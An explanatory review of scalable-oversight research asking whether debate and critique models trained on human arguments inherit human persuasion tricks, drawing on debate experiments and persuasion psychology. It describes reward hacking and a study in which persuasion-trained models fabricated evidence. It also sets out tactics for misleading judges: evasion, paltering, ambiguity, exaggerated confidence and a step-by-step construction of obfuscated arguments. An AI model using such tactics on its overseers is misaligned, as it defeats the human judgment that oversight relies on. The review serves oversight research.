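# Do oversight models trained on human arguments inherit human persuasion tricks?

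## What are oversight models, and where do human arguments enter their training?

An oversight model is an AI model that argues, debates or criticises to help a judge assess an answer the judge could not easily check alone. The judge, a person or a weaker AI model, reads the arguments and decides which answer is right. Researchers build oversight models because AI systems increasingly produce work that their supervisors cannot verify unaided, a problem known as scalable oversight.

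Many oversight models learn to argue partly from human-written arguments. People argue to win as well as to inform, and their debates and reviews contain confident assertions, selective quotations and arguments that merely sound plausible. A model that learns from such text might pick up those habits and use them on the judge it is supposed to help. No known study tests this whole process, from human text to misled judge, so the evidence comes from studies of its separate steps.

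### Why a judge needs help

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) sorted tasks by how a human can supervise them. People can demonstrate some tasks, such as labelling an image. Nobody can demonstrate others, such as a robot's backflip, but people can recognise success. In the third group, people can't tell whether an answer is right even when they see it, because the flaw is too subtle. Plenty of ordinary work falls in this group, including graduate-level physics solutions, which take expertise to check, and literature reviews, which take more hours to check than most reviewers have.

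Human raters already miss errors that models can find. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) reports that a model OpenAI's researchers trained to find errors in other models' answers found hundreds in ChatGPT training data that human raters had marked "flawless". Missed errors matter more when the ratings are also used for training. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) warns that a model might then learn to produce solutions that look good to the evaluator but have systematic flaws that exploit human biases.

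### Debate, consultancy and critique

In debate, two models argue before a judge. In the basic game of Irving and colleagues, both agents see a question, each states an answer, and they take turns making short statements. A human then decides which agent gave the most true and useful information, and one agent's win is the other's loss. In their example, the question is where to go on holiday, and Alice says Alaska while Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't have to survey everything about both places, because they can follow one line of objections and replies until it reaches a point they can settle. The method depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, which Irving and colleagues treat as an empirical claim.

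Later experiments changed the rules. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) assigned the answers, so one debater always had to defend a wrong one. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) instead let a proposer write its own solution and a critic agree or disagree with it. This format is closer to checking than to advocacy, though it still depends on the judge verifying the critic's claims rather than trusting them.

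In consultancy, the comparison case, a single model argues for an assigned answer without an opponent. The assigned answer is correct half the time. Michael and colleagues designed consultancy as a worst-case version of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard method in which people rate a model's outputs and the model is trained to get higher ratings. They write that if the raters cannot tell true outputs from false ones, RLHF will train models merely to sound truthful.

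A critique model does a smaller job than a debater. It takes a question and an answer and writes comments that point out flaws, and a person can check each comment.

One worry about debate is that rewarding a model for winning also rewards it for manipulating the judge. When asked about this after a talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a member of the New York University team behind several of the debate experiments said that the method relies on the other debater to point out the manipulation, and on judges who accept arguments only from debaters working in good faith. So the reward for winning does not prevent manipulation by itself.

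### Imitation training and reward training

Imitation training adjusts a model to predict example texts word by word. Developers do this first on enormous quantities of text, much of it from the web (pretraining), and often again on a small chosen set (supervised fine-tuning). To build their critique model, Saunders and colleagues paid people to write critiques of summaries, then fine-tuned a language model to predict those critiques, scoring it only on the words of the critique and not on the passage under discussion. The procedure has no separate test of whether a critique is fair, so the model is trained to predict any unfair critiques left in the data just as it is the good ones.

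Reward training works from scores. The model writes something, a judge or a scoring model rates it, and training makes highly rated outputs more likely. McAleese and colleagues trained their critic, CriticGPT, in this order:

1. They sampled several critiques of each answer from the model.
2. Human contractors rated the critiques.
3. A second model, the reward model, learned to predict those ratings.
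4. A reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the critic so that the reward model scored its critiques more highly.
5. At the time of use, a search procedure generated many candidate critiques and picked among them by reward-model score and length.

Reward training is attractive because it doesn't require anyone to write an ideal critique. But it optimizes the model for the score, so where the score differs from real quality, the model can gain by following the score instead of quality, which researchers call reward hacking. Reward training can also produce behavior that nobody demonstrated, good or bad, while imitation limits a model roughly to what its examples contain.

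### A pipeline from 2024

Real projects usually combine the two methods. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) describes a well-documented example. Debaters gave two speeches each, arguing over multiple-choice questions about short stories. They could read the story, but the judge saw only their arguments and the passages they quoted, with each quotation automatically marked to show whether it really came from the text.

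The team started with Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta that could already follow instructions. They fine-tuned it on 2,574 debate speeches, along with general instruction-following examples so that it would not lose that ability. Of the speeches, 564 came from 97 debates between people, which Michael and colleagues had collected, largely from members of New York University's debate team. The other 2,010 came from GPT-4-Turbo, an OpenAI model, in an earlier experiment that generated 32 candidate speeches at a time and kept the best. People therefore wrote about 22% of the debate speeches, and they had an incentive to persuade, because each debater's score rose with the probability the judge finally gave their answer. Every debate had someone assigned to the wrong answer, so in a good share of these speeches, a practised student debater was trying to make a false answer convincing.

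The judge also needed training. An unmodified GPT-4-Turbo gave overconfident probabilities and agreed with a lone consultant 72% of the time, even though consultants defended the right answer only half the time. The team therefore fine-tuned it on 851 debate transcripts and 760 consultancy transcripts, training it to predict the human judge's verdict and stated confidence rather than the correct answer. The team estimated that roughly one in ten of these verdicts might be wrong.

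Arnesen and colleagues then trained the model on rewards, using a modified form of direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO takes two outputs written for the same prompt and makes the better one more probable relative to the worse, while a penalty keeps the model close to where it started. They got these pairs by having the model debate a copy of itself. On each of the chosen side's turns, the model wrote two speeches instead of one, and the debate split into two branches. Two turns gave four finished transcripts and three pairs of speeches. For each transcript, the judge model output its confidence in the chosen side's answer, and each speech received the average confidence over the transcripts that contained it.

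Ordinary DPO records only which speech won. The modified version also used the margin. If $r_0$ and $r_1$ are the judge's confidences after the two speeches, training aimed for a model that prefers the first speech with probability

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\gamma (r_0 - r_1)}}$$

where the team set $\gamma$ to 7 for debate. Suppose one speech leaves the judge 80% confident and its rival 60%. The difference is 0.2, multiplying by 7 gives 1.4, and the target preference comes out at about 80%. Two speeches that leave the judge equally confident give 50%, so that pair teaches no preference. The team ran two rounds of this, adding 7,512 pairs from 1,252 questions each time.

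That formula does not include the correct answer, so truth can influence the debater only if true answers are easier to make convincing to the judge. The instructions also gave the model the goal of winning by persuading the judge, though they required it to support every statement with evidence and logical reasoning.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) departs from this recipe. Its reward training started directly from a far stronger Gemini model that had already been through general fine-tuning. One copy wrote solutions to mathematics problems, another criticised them, and a weaker Gemini model with fixed weights judged. The paper describes no stage in which the model imitates human debaters. Without such a stage, human habits have one fewer way into training, but others remain.

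### Three routes for human tricks

Human arguments enter training most directly as text the model learns to imitate. This includes the 564 human speeches in the 2024 pipeline and the human-written critiques used to train the critique model of Saunders and colleagues. It also includes pretraining data, which is much harder to remove. Llama 3 and the Gemini model were both trained on vast amounts of human argument from the web before being shown any debate transcripts. Even the GPT-4-Turbo speeches are partly human in origin, since that model also learned to write from human text. Deleting the human debates would therefore reduce the amount of human argument in a model's training but come nowhere near eliminating it.

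Persuasion tricks can also enter training through human verdicts, even without human arguments. Suppose human judges give too much weight to a confident tone. A judge model that learns to predict their verdicts will probably do the same, and reward training will then favour confident speeches, even if no debater in the training data sounded confident. CriticGPT is exposed to this risk through its contractors' ratings. McAleese and colleagues knew that style affects such ratings. Partly for that reason, they had contractors insert bugs into code and then rate critiques of that code, so that a rater already knew of at least one real fault a good critique should catch.

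The last route is rediscovery, where a model that tries many approaches under reward may find a trick that works on the judge without copying anyone. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, trained models to act as prosecutors before an AI juror and rewarded them for how far the juror's belief moved towards conviction. Fabricated evidence became more common. Logical appeals were also associated with larger shifts in belief, but the reward did not distinguish honest shifts from dishonest ones. The models had already learned from human text, so this is not quite a clean case of rediscovery. A model that seems to invent a trick under reward may only be using a trick from that text more often.

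The routes need different fixes. Cleaning the training texts does not correct biased verdicts. Better verdicts would help with the second route, but they would help with rediscovery only if the judge that assigns the reward also improves.

### When a persuasive move misleads

Persuasion is not a fault in itself. An oversight model is meant to change a judge's mind when it has good grounds, for example by showing them a decisive quotation. Bad persuasion therefore needs its own definition.

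Call any recurring way of presenting a case a persuasive move: stating it confidently, say, or quoting evidence, or citing an authority. How much a move should count depends on how often it accompanies true answers compared with false ones. The ratio of those two frequencies is the likelihood ratio, and Bayes' rule says what to do with it:

$$\frac{P(\text{true} \mid \text{move})}{P(\text{false} \mid \text{move})} = \frac{P(\text{true})}{P(\text{false})} \times \frac{P(\text{move} \mid \text{true})}{P(\text{move} \mid \text{false})}$$

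A misleading move is one that shifts the judge's belief further than this ratio warrants.

In an invented example, confident wording appears in 60% of cases where the answer is true and 55% of cases where it is false. The likelihood ratio is 0.60/0.55, or about 1.09. Confident wording is therefore very weak evidence, and a judge who starts at even odds should move only to odds of 1.09 to 1, a probability of about 52%. A judge who moves to 65% has been misled, because that would be right only if confident wording were almost twice as common with true answers as with false ones.

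Suppose a passage stating the answer appears in 80% of true cases and 20% of false ones. The ratio is 4, so the judge should go from 50% to 80%. That shift is much bigger than the one to 65%, but it doesn't mislead anyone. To tell whether a passage misleads the judge, we therefore have to compare the shift it causes with the shift the evidence justifies.

The kind of move a debater makes also matters less than one might expect. In a sample debate from Arnesen and colleagues, two debaters disagree about why a family is travelling together. One quotes a character's plans for a growing community to argue that they are missionaries. The other quotes the grandfather on his hundred million dollars to argue that they are after money. Both quotations are genuine, and at most one answer is right. If debaters on either side can nearly always find something to quote, then quotations appear about as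 often with right answers as with wrong ones, a ratio close to 1, and the judge has to weigh their content.

The ratio can also change during training. If reward training teaches a model to sound confident every time, both frequencies become 100%, the ratio falls to 1, and confidence carries no information. A judge who still moves to 65% is then further off than before. Arnesen and colleagues similarly argue that if strategies such as repetition and baseless claims persuade equally well regardless of the truth, rewarding them should not make judges more accurate.

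The same idea works for a whole oversight procedure. In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) run an oversight method once with an agent arguing for the true answer and once with an agent arguing for the false one. They then take the difference between the logarithms of the probabilities the judge gives to each agent's answer. If the judge gives the truthful agent's answer 80% and the lying agent's answer 60%, the difference is about 0.29. If the judge gives 65% to any confident speaker's answer, true or not, the difference is zero, and an agent facing that judge gains nothing by telling the truth.

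Both calculations need questions whose answers the experimenters already know, which is why much of this research uses mathematics problems or short stories with an answer key. But oversight is most needed in cases where nobody knows the answer.

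## Which persuasive moves in human argument mislead people?

Most persuasion research measures how far a move shifts belief but not how often it accompanies true claims, so it can't show whether the move misleads. For example, researchers write two versions of a message about exercise or seat belts, show them to different people, and compare how many agree, without considering whether the message is true. Confidence is the main exception, because an experimenter can invent advisers and decide separately how confident they sound and how often they are right.

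### Confident framing

People tend to assume that a confident speaker knows more, a shortcut psychologists call the confidence heuristic. Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, tested it on 377 people, mostly students, who guessed the weights of five strangers from photographs. Participants made a first guess, saw a fictional adviser's estimate, and could then revise. Some advisers claimed to be about 95% sure and others about 30%, and advisers of either type could be right about all five photographs or wrong about all five. Confidence was equally common among right and wrong advisers (a likelihood ratio of 1), so a judge who knew this would have ignored it.

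Participants who got no feedback on their adviser's accuracy moved 93% of the way from their own guess to a confident adviser's estimate, but only 60% of the way to a hesitant one's. Whether the adviser was right made almost no difference (77% against 79%). The experiment tested both parts of the definition of a misleading move, and confidence met both. Relying on confidence was still understandable, because outside the laboratory it often does go with accuracy, if weakly, and nobody had told the participants that the experimenters had removed the link.

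Another group could pay for feedback with a lottery ticket, and their behaviour is more worrying for oversight. They bought feedback an average of 1.58 times out of five when the adviser was hesitant, but only 0.63 times when the adviser was confident. Confidence shifted their estimates and also made them less likely to check the advice, and checking was the only way to expose a bad adviser.

In a separate study of 184 people, where feedback was free, Sah and colleagues found that participants moved 84% of the way towards accurate advisers and 54% towards inaccurate ones. The advisers' confidence had no significant effect on how far participants moved, and participants gave the lowest credibility ratings to advisers who were confident but wrong. MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney got a similar result in a setting closer to a debate, with two experiments where people chose between opposing witnesses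 to a car accident. Once participants had evidence about each witness's record, they believed the witness whose confidence was in line with that record.

But speakers can escape the penalty for being wrong if they show confidence through their manner rather than their claims. In *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?*, Tenney, Meikle and colleagues (2019) had 444 online participants choose a partner for a paid task from two candidates, one confident and one cautious. Half the participants read what each candidate had written about their own performance. The other half watched videos in which the candidates only gave background about themselves, the confident one sprawling across the chairs and speaking firmly. In both groups, a little over two thirds chose the confident candidate. All participants then learned that both candidates had scored below average. Of those who had read the written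 claims, 60% now chose the cautious candidate, while 67% of those who had watched the videos chose the confident one. A repeat with 201 people and a different task gave nearly the same figures.

Tenney and colleagues attribute this to plausible deniability, because a score can disprove a boast but not a posture. When they tied the body language to a specific claim, it did harm the speaker. Written debates have no body language, but a debater can still sound assured without making a checkable claim. That might offer the same protection, though the experiments did not test it.

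Constant feedback doesn't fully solve the problem either. In *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* (Zonca, Giampino and colleagues, 2026), 89 people across two experiments judged which way a cloud of dots was moving, with advice from seven artificial advisers. Participants saw the right answer after every trial. In the first experiment, they gave more weight to more accurate advisers, but an adviser's average confidence counted for nearly as much, regardless of accuracy (estimated effects of 0.28 for confidence and 0.29 for accuracy). They also responded more to an adviser's confidence on a given trial when it was a good guide to whether the adviser was right.

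The confidence heuristic can also work very well. In one experiment from *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge* (Pulford, Colman and colleagues, 2018), 82 students worked in pairs to decide which of two shapes was closer in size to a target. One partner saw a target that made the answer fairly obvious, while the other saw one that left them guessing. Both earned most if they agreed on the right shape. Partners with strong evidence were more confident, and pairs settled on their answer in 86% of trials and on the other partner's in 8%. Confidence tracked the truth here, so following it helped. The effect was about as strong over instant messaging as face to face, so confidence seems to come across well enough in writing. However, the design doesn't isolate tone, because partners with strong evidence could also describe what they saw and tended to suggest an answer first.

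These results differ from those of Sah and colleagues mostly in whether the speaker has a reason to be honest. Pulford and colleagues limit the heuristic to people with common interests, and point out that a used-car dealer's confidence shouldn't persuade anyone. *Own and others' confidence in social information use* (2026) similarly concludes that trusting confident people may be justified when everyone shares a goal, but leaves listeners open to people who fake confidence. A debater assigned to defend the wrong answer is much closer to the dealer than to someone who shares the listener's goal. Rivalry may make this worse. Moore and Bazerman (2023), in *Leadership & overconfidence*, describe a confidence "arms race" in which politicians try to look surer than their opponents.

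### Selective evidence

A one-sided message gives only the case for its conclusion, while a two-sided message also mentions objections. Mike Allen's *Meta‐analysis comparing the persuasiveness of one‐sided and two‐sided messages* (1991) found that two-sided messages with refutation were the most persuasive, followed by one-sided messages, then two-sided messages without refutation. *Testing a model of message sidedness* (1990) reports the same order in an experiment with 17 different messages. Daniel O'Keefe's later and much larger meta-analysis also found two-sided messages more persuasive, provided that they answered the objections they raised. It covered 107 studies and 20,111 participants, according to *Balanced Arguments Are More Persuasive*, a psychology blog post.

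This gives a persuader a bad incentive. Suppose a debater knows of two passages in a story that count against their answer, but has a good reply to only one. The findings suggest the debater would be most persuasive if they brought up that passage, which makes them look fair, and kept quiet about the other. The judge then hears the objections that have answers and misses the ones that matter most. The studies measured only persuasion, so they don't show how often one-sided messages are false.

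The differences are also small. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, gathered meta-analyses of 30 message design choices, including sidedness, evidence type, language intensity and metaphor, covering 1,149 studies and 280,591 participants. The median effect was a correlation of 0.10, or roughly a fifth of a standard deviation between the two versions of a message. They calculated the range in which the result of the next similar study would probably fall, and for 28 of the 30 choices that range included effects in the opposite direction. So a writer can't count on the form that works better on average to work better in a particular case.

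These figures compare two versions of a message, so they don't show that messages fail to persuade. They do count against the idea that some set of rhetorical tricks reliably works. The much larger effect of confidence in the experiment by Sah and colleagues is probably due to the task. A participant looking at a stranger's head and shoulders had almost no other information, whereas someone reading about seat belts already has opinions and can think about the reasons given.

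People can also deceive by selecting true statements that create a false impression, a practice called paltering. For example, a seller asked about a car's engine trouble might answer that it started perfectly this morning. In a 2017 study of negotiations, Todd Rogers and colleagues found that paltering was common and that many negotiators preferred it to outright lying. Palterers defended their statements as true, while the people they deceived objected to the false impression. Paltering clearly works against the truth, because the speaker knows that the listener's conclusion will be wrong. A tool that marks quotations as genuine, like the one in the 2024 debate pipeline, wouldn't catch a palter, since the quotation really is in the text.

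### Appeals to plausibility

Some moves make a claim feel right without giving any reason to believe it. In the best-known experiment on irrelevant detail, published in 2008, Deena Weisberg and colleagues gave people good and bad explanations of psychological findings, some with a phrase about brain regions that added nothing to the logic. People without expertise found the explanations more satisfying with the phrase, and the effect was most striking for the bad explanations. Neuroscience experts were not misled. The study bears on truth, or at least quality, because the researchers knew in advance which explanations were circular. A related claim, that pictures of brains make an argument more convincing, has held up poorly in replications.

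Repetition also makes people more likely to rate a statement as true, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. It happens with false statements as well as true ones, sometimes even when people know the right answer. The usual explanation is fluency, meaning that a familiar sentence is easier to process and people mistake that ease for a sign of truth. Clear print can have a similar effect. In these experiments the researchers choose which statements to repeat, so repetition is not evidence of truth and any gain in belief is unwarranted. Outside the laboratory, repetition may be some evidence when several people independently report the same thing, but a debater who makes the same point in every speech adds no new evidence.

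Jargon is harder to classify because it can signal expertise, as the brain talk did, but it also makes text harder to read, which should reduce fluency. Which effect is stronger presumably depends on the reader, and a judge who can't follow the technical argument is most likely to take the vocabulary as a sign of competence.

Appeals to authority may be less persuasive than their reputation suggests. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) used an AI model to score persuaders' messages for logic, emotion and appeals to authority or character. Greater use of appeals to authority or character was associated with less belief change, both in the researchers' own 32 conversations between people and an AI persuader and in 750 cases from an earlier debate experiment. Logic and emotion showed no clear link to belief change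 in either dataset. The evidence is thin, because the result from the 32 conversations was barely statistically significant and the messages were not randomly assigned. Persuaders may fall back on authority when they are already losing. The study also measured only agreement with statements such as "Social media are making people stupid", so it doesn't show whether the appeals were sound.

### What dual-process theories predict for a judge

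Psychologists usually use a dual-process account to explain when such cues work. In the Elaboration Likelihood Model, which Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed in the 1980s, people weigh a message's arguments if they are both willing and able to think about it, and otherwise rely on cues such as the speaker's confidence or the number of points made. Shelly Chaiken's heuristic-systematic model makes a similar distinction, but both processes can operate at once, so a cue can affect how someone interprets an ambiguous argument. In her model, people also stop thinking once they feel sure enough, which would explain why participants bought so little feedback on confident advisers.

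On either theory, paying a judge to be accurate helps only if the judge can tell good arguments from bad. Oversight judges often want to be accurate but can't tell the difference, so incentives alone may not protect them. Sah and colleagues paid their participants for accuracy, but those without feedback still followed confidence, because trying harder doesn't help someone work out a person's weight from a photograph of their face.

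The theories have had mixed success as predictors. Allen's meta-analysis tested the Elaboration Likelihood Model, which he took to imply that the better type of message would depend on whether the audience already agreed. The results instead fit the discounting hypothesis, a simpler idea that people find a speaker less credible who seems to be hiding the other side. O'Keefe and Hoeken found that effects mostly did not become larger or more consistent once researchers specified the audience or the type of message, although the conditions that researchers record may be too crude to capture how hard people were thinking.

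Thinking harder does not always help people reject false claims. *Debunking*, a meta-analysis covering 6,878 participants, found that false beliefs persisted more after correction when people had come up with their own reasons for them. A judge who has worked out why a false answer makes sense may therefore be harder to correct than one who barely paid attention.

### Are people more vigilant than this suggests?

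Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber think people are not gullible. With colleagues, they argue that people have abilities, which they call epistemic vigilance, for judging who to trust and whether a claim holds together. They reason from evolution that if speakers could easily mislead listeners, listeners would do better to stop listening, and communication would not have lasted. They also argue that people are lazy in producing reasons for their own views but demanding in assessing other people's, which would make argument a fairly good way of finding the truth.

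Much of the evidence suggests that people are not easily misled. Participants with free feedback followed accurate advisers and marked down overconfident ones. Zonca and colleagues found that people trusted advice too little, giving it an average weight of 0.36 when 0.5 would have been right because advisers were about as accurate as participants. The small effects in O'Keefe and Hoeken's review also suggest that rhetorical questions don't easily sway audiences. Pulford and colleagues note that when a problem has a demonstrable answer, someone who knows it can sometimes persuade others with arguments even without sounding confident.

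In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) had 1,035 people discuss everyday questions with an AI model, which in some conditions had a hidden agenda. They then applied four existing methods for detecting manipulation to the conversations. The detected tactics did not correlate with how far people's beliefs moved. People may have resisted the tactics, as Mercier and Sperber would expect, but it is just as possible that the methods were designed to detect the wrong ones.

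Other results are harder to reconcile with vigilance. *Perceptual judgments are resistant to the advisor's perceived level of trustworthiness*, a 2025 experiment, found that people were about equally confident in their decisions after hearing from a trustworthy-seeming adviser (62.6%) and an untrustworthy-seeming one (62.9%). Agreement with the adviser had a much larger effect, raising confidence from 55.6% to 70%.

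*Inoculating the Public against Misinformation about Climate Change* (2017) is especially useful because it tested both an accurate message and a misleading one. Reading about the scientific consensus on climate change raised people's estimates of how many scientists agree by about 20 percentage points, while reading only the misleading message lowered them by 9. When people read the accurate message and then the misleading one, the gain fell to half a percentage point. Adding a general warning about misleading tactics preserved a third of the original gain, and a detailed warning preserved two thirds.

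These findings conflict less than they appear to, because people did well when they had a track record to consult or an argument they could follow to the end, and badly when they had neither. Without feedback, participants in the experiment by Sah and colleagues had no way to judge advisers' accuracy, and they rated accurate and inaccurate advisers as equally accurate, at 3.2 each. Mercier and Sperber's view is therefore more reassuring about questions the judge could check anyway than about the questions for which researchers build oversight models.

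### What wins on ChangeMyView

Laboratory messages are short and artificial, so researchers also study arguments that people write for their own reasons. On ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum, users post an opinion and invite others to change it. The original poster awards a "delta" to a reply that succeeds. In 2016, Chenhao Tan and colleagues built a research corpus from the forum with 20,626 posts and about 1.26 million comments, all written before AI models could have produced them.

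Tan and colleagues compared replies that won a delta with similar ones that didn't. Winning replies tended to be longer and to use different content words from the original post, which suggests that they brought in something new. They also contained more hedges, such as "may" and "perhaps", whereas the confidence heuristic would suggest fewer. Unlike people guessing a stranger's weight, posters are defending their own opinions, and a softer tone may make it easier for them to back down.

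Dönmez and Falenska (2026), in *I understand your perspective*, analyzed the social and political posts from the same corpus. Of 864,890 comments, 7,254 (about 0.8%) counted as having changed the poster's view. They used automatic classifiers to look for nine social functions of language, such as sharing knowledge, expressing trust or showing conflict. Comments that changed views more often conveyed knowledge and similarity, meaning common interests or outlook. Knowledge sounds like a good reason to change one's mind, but having a lot in common with someone doesn't make them right. The classifiers detect only whether a comment sounds informative, however, so a made-up statistic would probably count as knowledge too.

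Dönmez and Falenska measure each association with an odds ratio. If $p_{\Delta}$ is the share of winning comments with some feature and $p_0$ is the share of other comments with it, then

$$\text{OR} = \frac{p_{\Delta}/(1-p_{\Delta})}{p_0/(1-p_0)}$$

If 30% of winning comments and 20% of the others conveyed similarity, the odds ratio would be about 1.7. This ratio compares comments that persuaded with comments that did not, while the likelihood ratio that defines a misleading move compares true claims with false ones. A feature could therefore have an odds ratio of 1.7 for winning and still be equally common in true and false arguments.

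A delta can't fill that gap, because the only judge is the poster, who is usually not an expert and has volunteered to be persuaded. Many of the topics, such as whether a policy is fair, have no right answer to check against. Even when there is one, the delta records only that the poster's view changed. Someone who argues a poster out of a correct belief earns the same delta as someone who corrects a mistake, and the corpus doesn't label which happened.

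## Did human debaters mislead judges in oversight experiments?

In debate experiments, unlike on ChangeMyView, researchers know which answer is right. Several teams have run these experiments with people in every role, so the transcripts show how people argue for a false answer when they want to win.

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) argued for starting with human debaters because AI models at the time couldn't hold a useful debate in ordinary language. Much of the uncertainty about debate also concerned the human judge, which researchers could study without any AI. Irving and Askell suspected that debate amplifies a judge's existing tendencies, so a judge who accepts corrections would become less biased, while one who welcomes misleading evidence would get more of it. Nobody knew which kind of judge people tend to be.

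Irving and Askell wanted to know whether the winning strategy is honest for any given task and judge. They asked about the winning strategy because people picked at random may be bad liars, and an experiment with them would make debate look safer than it is. In one informal game, two people argued over whether a photograph showed a cat or a dog, and the judge could check only the single pixel that each revealed at the end. The honest player usually won. Irving and Askell didn't trust this result much, since the judge could also have found the right answer by giving each player 15 seconds to list details, which is hard for a human liar but perhaps not for a model.

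In an informal debate about theoretical computer science, however, the lay judge believed the liar. The judge had misunderstood the question and the honest debater never realised, so the liar didn't need a clever trick. In the next debate, the judge could ask questions throughout.

### Tactics in the physics debates

*Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes a more determined attempt at OpenAI in 2019. Debaters argued over short, counterintuitive physics problems, such as whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube with an air bubble inside it melts. The team wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading. Free-text debates didn't work reliably, even when capable judges could question the debaters and spent about an hour. The team then dropped its planned statistical comparisons and concentrated on finding and fixing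 failures, so its write-ups show what dishonest debaters could do but not how often they succeeded.

The simplest tactic was evasion. In one debate, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same if the ice's density varied. The dishonest debater pretended not to understand and asked a different question. Judges lost track of which objections had been answered, and debaters kept repeating the best part of their case. The team responded with a structured format in which each debater makes a few short claims, the other objects, and one disputed claim becomes the whole subject of the next round. The judge decides the debate based on the last and narrowest round.

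Dishonest debaters also controlled how the debate was framed by breaking the problem down in the wrong way and then making claims that were individually true. This resembles paltering, which is misleading people with true statements. Honest debaters seemed to do worse when they spent the debate attacking the dishonest breakdown instead of giving their own. The team then changed the rules so that both sides presented a case at the same time and each attacked the other's. Later, the team also let debaters dispute whether a set of claims, even if true, supported the answer.

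Narrowing the debate to single claims made ambiguity a bigger problem. One dishonest argument said that when air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so water spills out of the tub. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but the water doesn't have to spill. If it means the ice and the air together, an increase would make the water spill, but the displacement doesn't increase. The debater could use whichever meaning defended the step being challenged.

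The team responded with cross-examination, which lets a debater question a copy of the opponent saved at an earlier point in the debate. The copy has no access to what was said later, so the opponent must either stick to one meaning, which exposes the false step, or risk contradicting themselves in front of the judge. Developers can save a copy of an AI model, but human debaters had to approximate this, for example by replaying the debate from the earlier point.

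In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe a numerical version of the confidence heuristic, in which a debater gains an advantage by overstating a probability. Suppose an honest debater correctly gives a claim a 98% chance of being true, and a dishonest one says 99.99%. If the debater who gave the true outcome the higher probability wins, the exaggerator wins 98% of the time. Barnes and Christiano therefore proposed a scoring rule that heavily penalizes confident mistakes. If each debater scores the base-2 logarithm of the probability they gave to the true outcome, the honest debater averages −0.14 and the exaggerator −0.27. They also discouraged debaters from repeatedly asking the same question to prolong the debate, by deducting a small part of the score for choosing the next topic.

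### The obfuscated arguments problem

None of these rules solved the last problem, which Barnes ran into while debating both sides of whether water squirts farther from one pipe than from another. She believed that, without friction, the distances had to be equal, because otherwise a perpetual motion machine would be possible. Playing the dishonest debater, she used Bernoulli's principle, which links faster flow to lower pressure, to argue that one jet would go farther. She was fairly sure this argument was wrong, but couldn't find the mistake when she played the honest debater.

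Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument. Both debaters know that the conclusion is false, but neither can locate the false step. They show how to build one in formal logic, where $A \Rightarrow F$ means "if A is true, then F is true" and fails only when A is true and F is false. Suppose a debater has to defend a false claim, F:

1. The debater picks a statement A that is about 50% likely to be true, and argues that A is true and that $A \Rightarrow F$. Exactly one of these is false, but nobody knows which.
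2. To defend A, the debater picks another uncertain statement, B, and argues that $B \Rightarrow A$ and that $(B \Rightarrow A) \Rightarrow A$.
3. To defend $A \Rightarrow F$, the debater does the same with a statement C, arguing that $C \Rightarrow (A \Rightarrow F)$ and that $(C \Rightarrow (A \Rightarrow F)) \Rightarrow (A \Rightarrow F)$.
4. The argument now has four steps, of which exactly one is false, each with a 25% chance. If A is false and B is true, for example, the false step is $B \Rightarrow A$.
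5. The debater keeps splitting steps in this way. After ten rounds there are 1,024 steps, and still only one is false.

If one step in a 1,024-step argument is false, an honest debater who challenges a step at random has a 1 in 1,024 chance of finding it. If the judge checks a random step, it will be correct with probability 1,023/1,024, compared with certainty for a sound argument. The likelihood ratio is about 1.001, so passing the check should barely change the judge's mind. A judge who takes the opponent's failure to find a flaw as strong evidence will be persuaded much more than they should be. Obfuscation is therefore misleading, even though it needs no confident wording and nearly every statement in it is true.

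Judges can't simply reject long arguments, because honest ones may be long too. Barnes and Christiano sketched two honest arguments for comparison, and each had about 30 steps with less than half of the argument written out. As far as they could tell, they could build an obfuscated argument for every physics question they were studying, and they had no fix. They were less sure that such arguments help much in free-text debates, where a dishonest debater already has easier tactics. The examples come from researchers who were trying to break the method, so they are better evidence of what skilled people can devise than of how people usually argue.

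### Two studies where arguments did not help

Judges can check little in a physics debate, but the text can settle many disputes over reading questions, which researchers at New York University used in two studies. In the first, *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired 14 freelance writers to read stories, mostly science fiction, and argue for assigned answers. Each argument had at most 500 characters and came with one to three quotations. When a judge chose the answer a writer had defended, the writer earned a bonus of 10 cents if it was right and 50 cents if it was wrong, because wrong answers are harder to defend. The team released 2,944 arguments, half of them for wrong answers, as a step towards training models to explain their answers.

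The 194 judges had 90 seconds with each story. On about half of the questions, the wrong answer had fooled hurried readers, and careful readers had judged it the best decoy. Judges got 68.0% of these questions right with the story alone, 73.3% when they also had the writers' quotations, and 71.7% when they had the arguments as well. Results were similar across all the questions, with the quotations helping judges but the arguments adding no further benefit.

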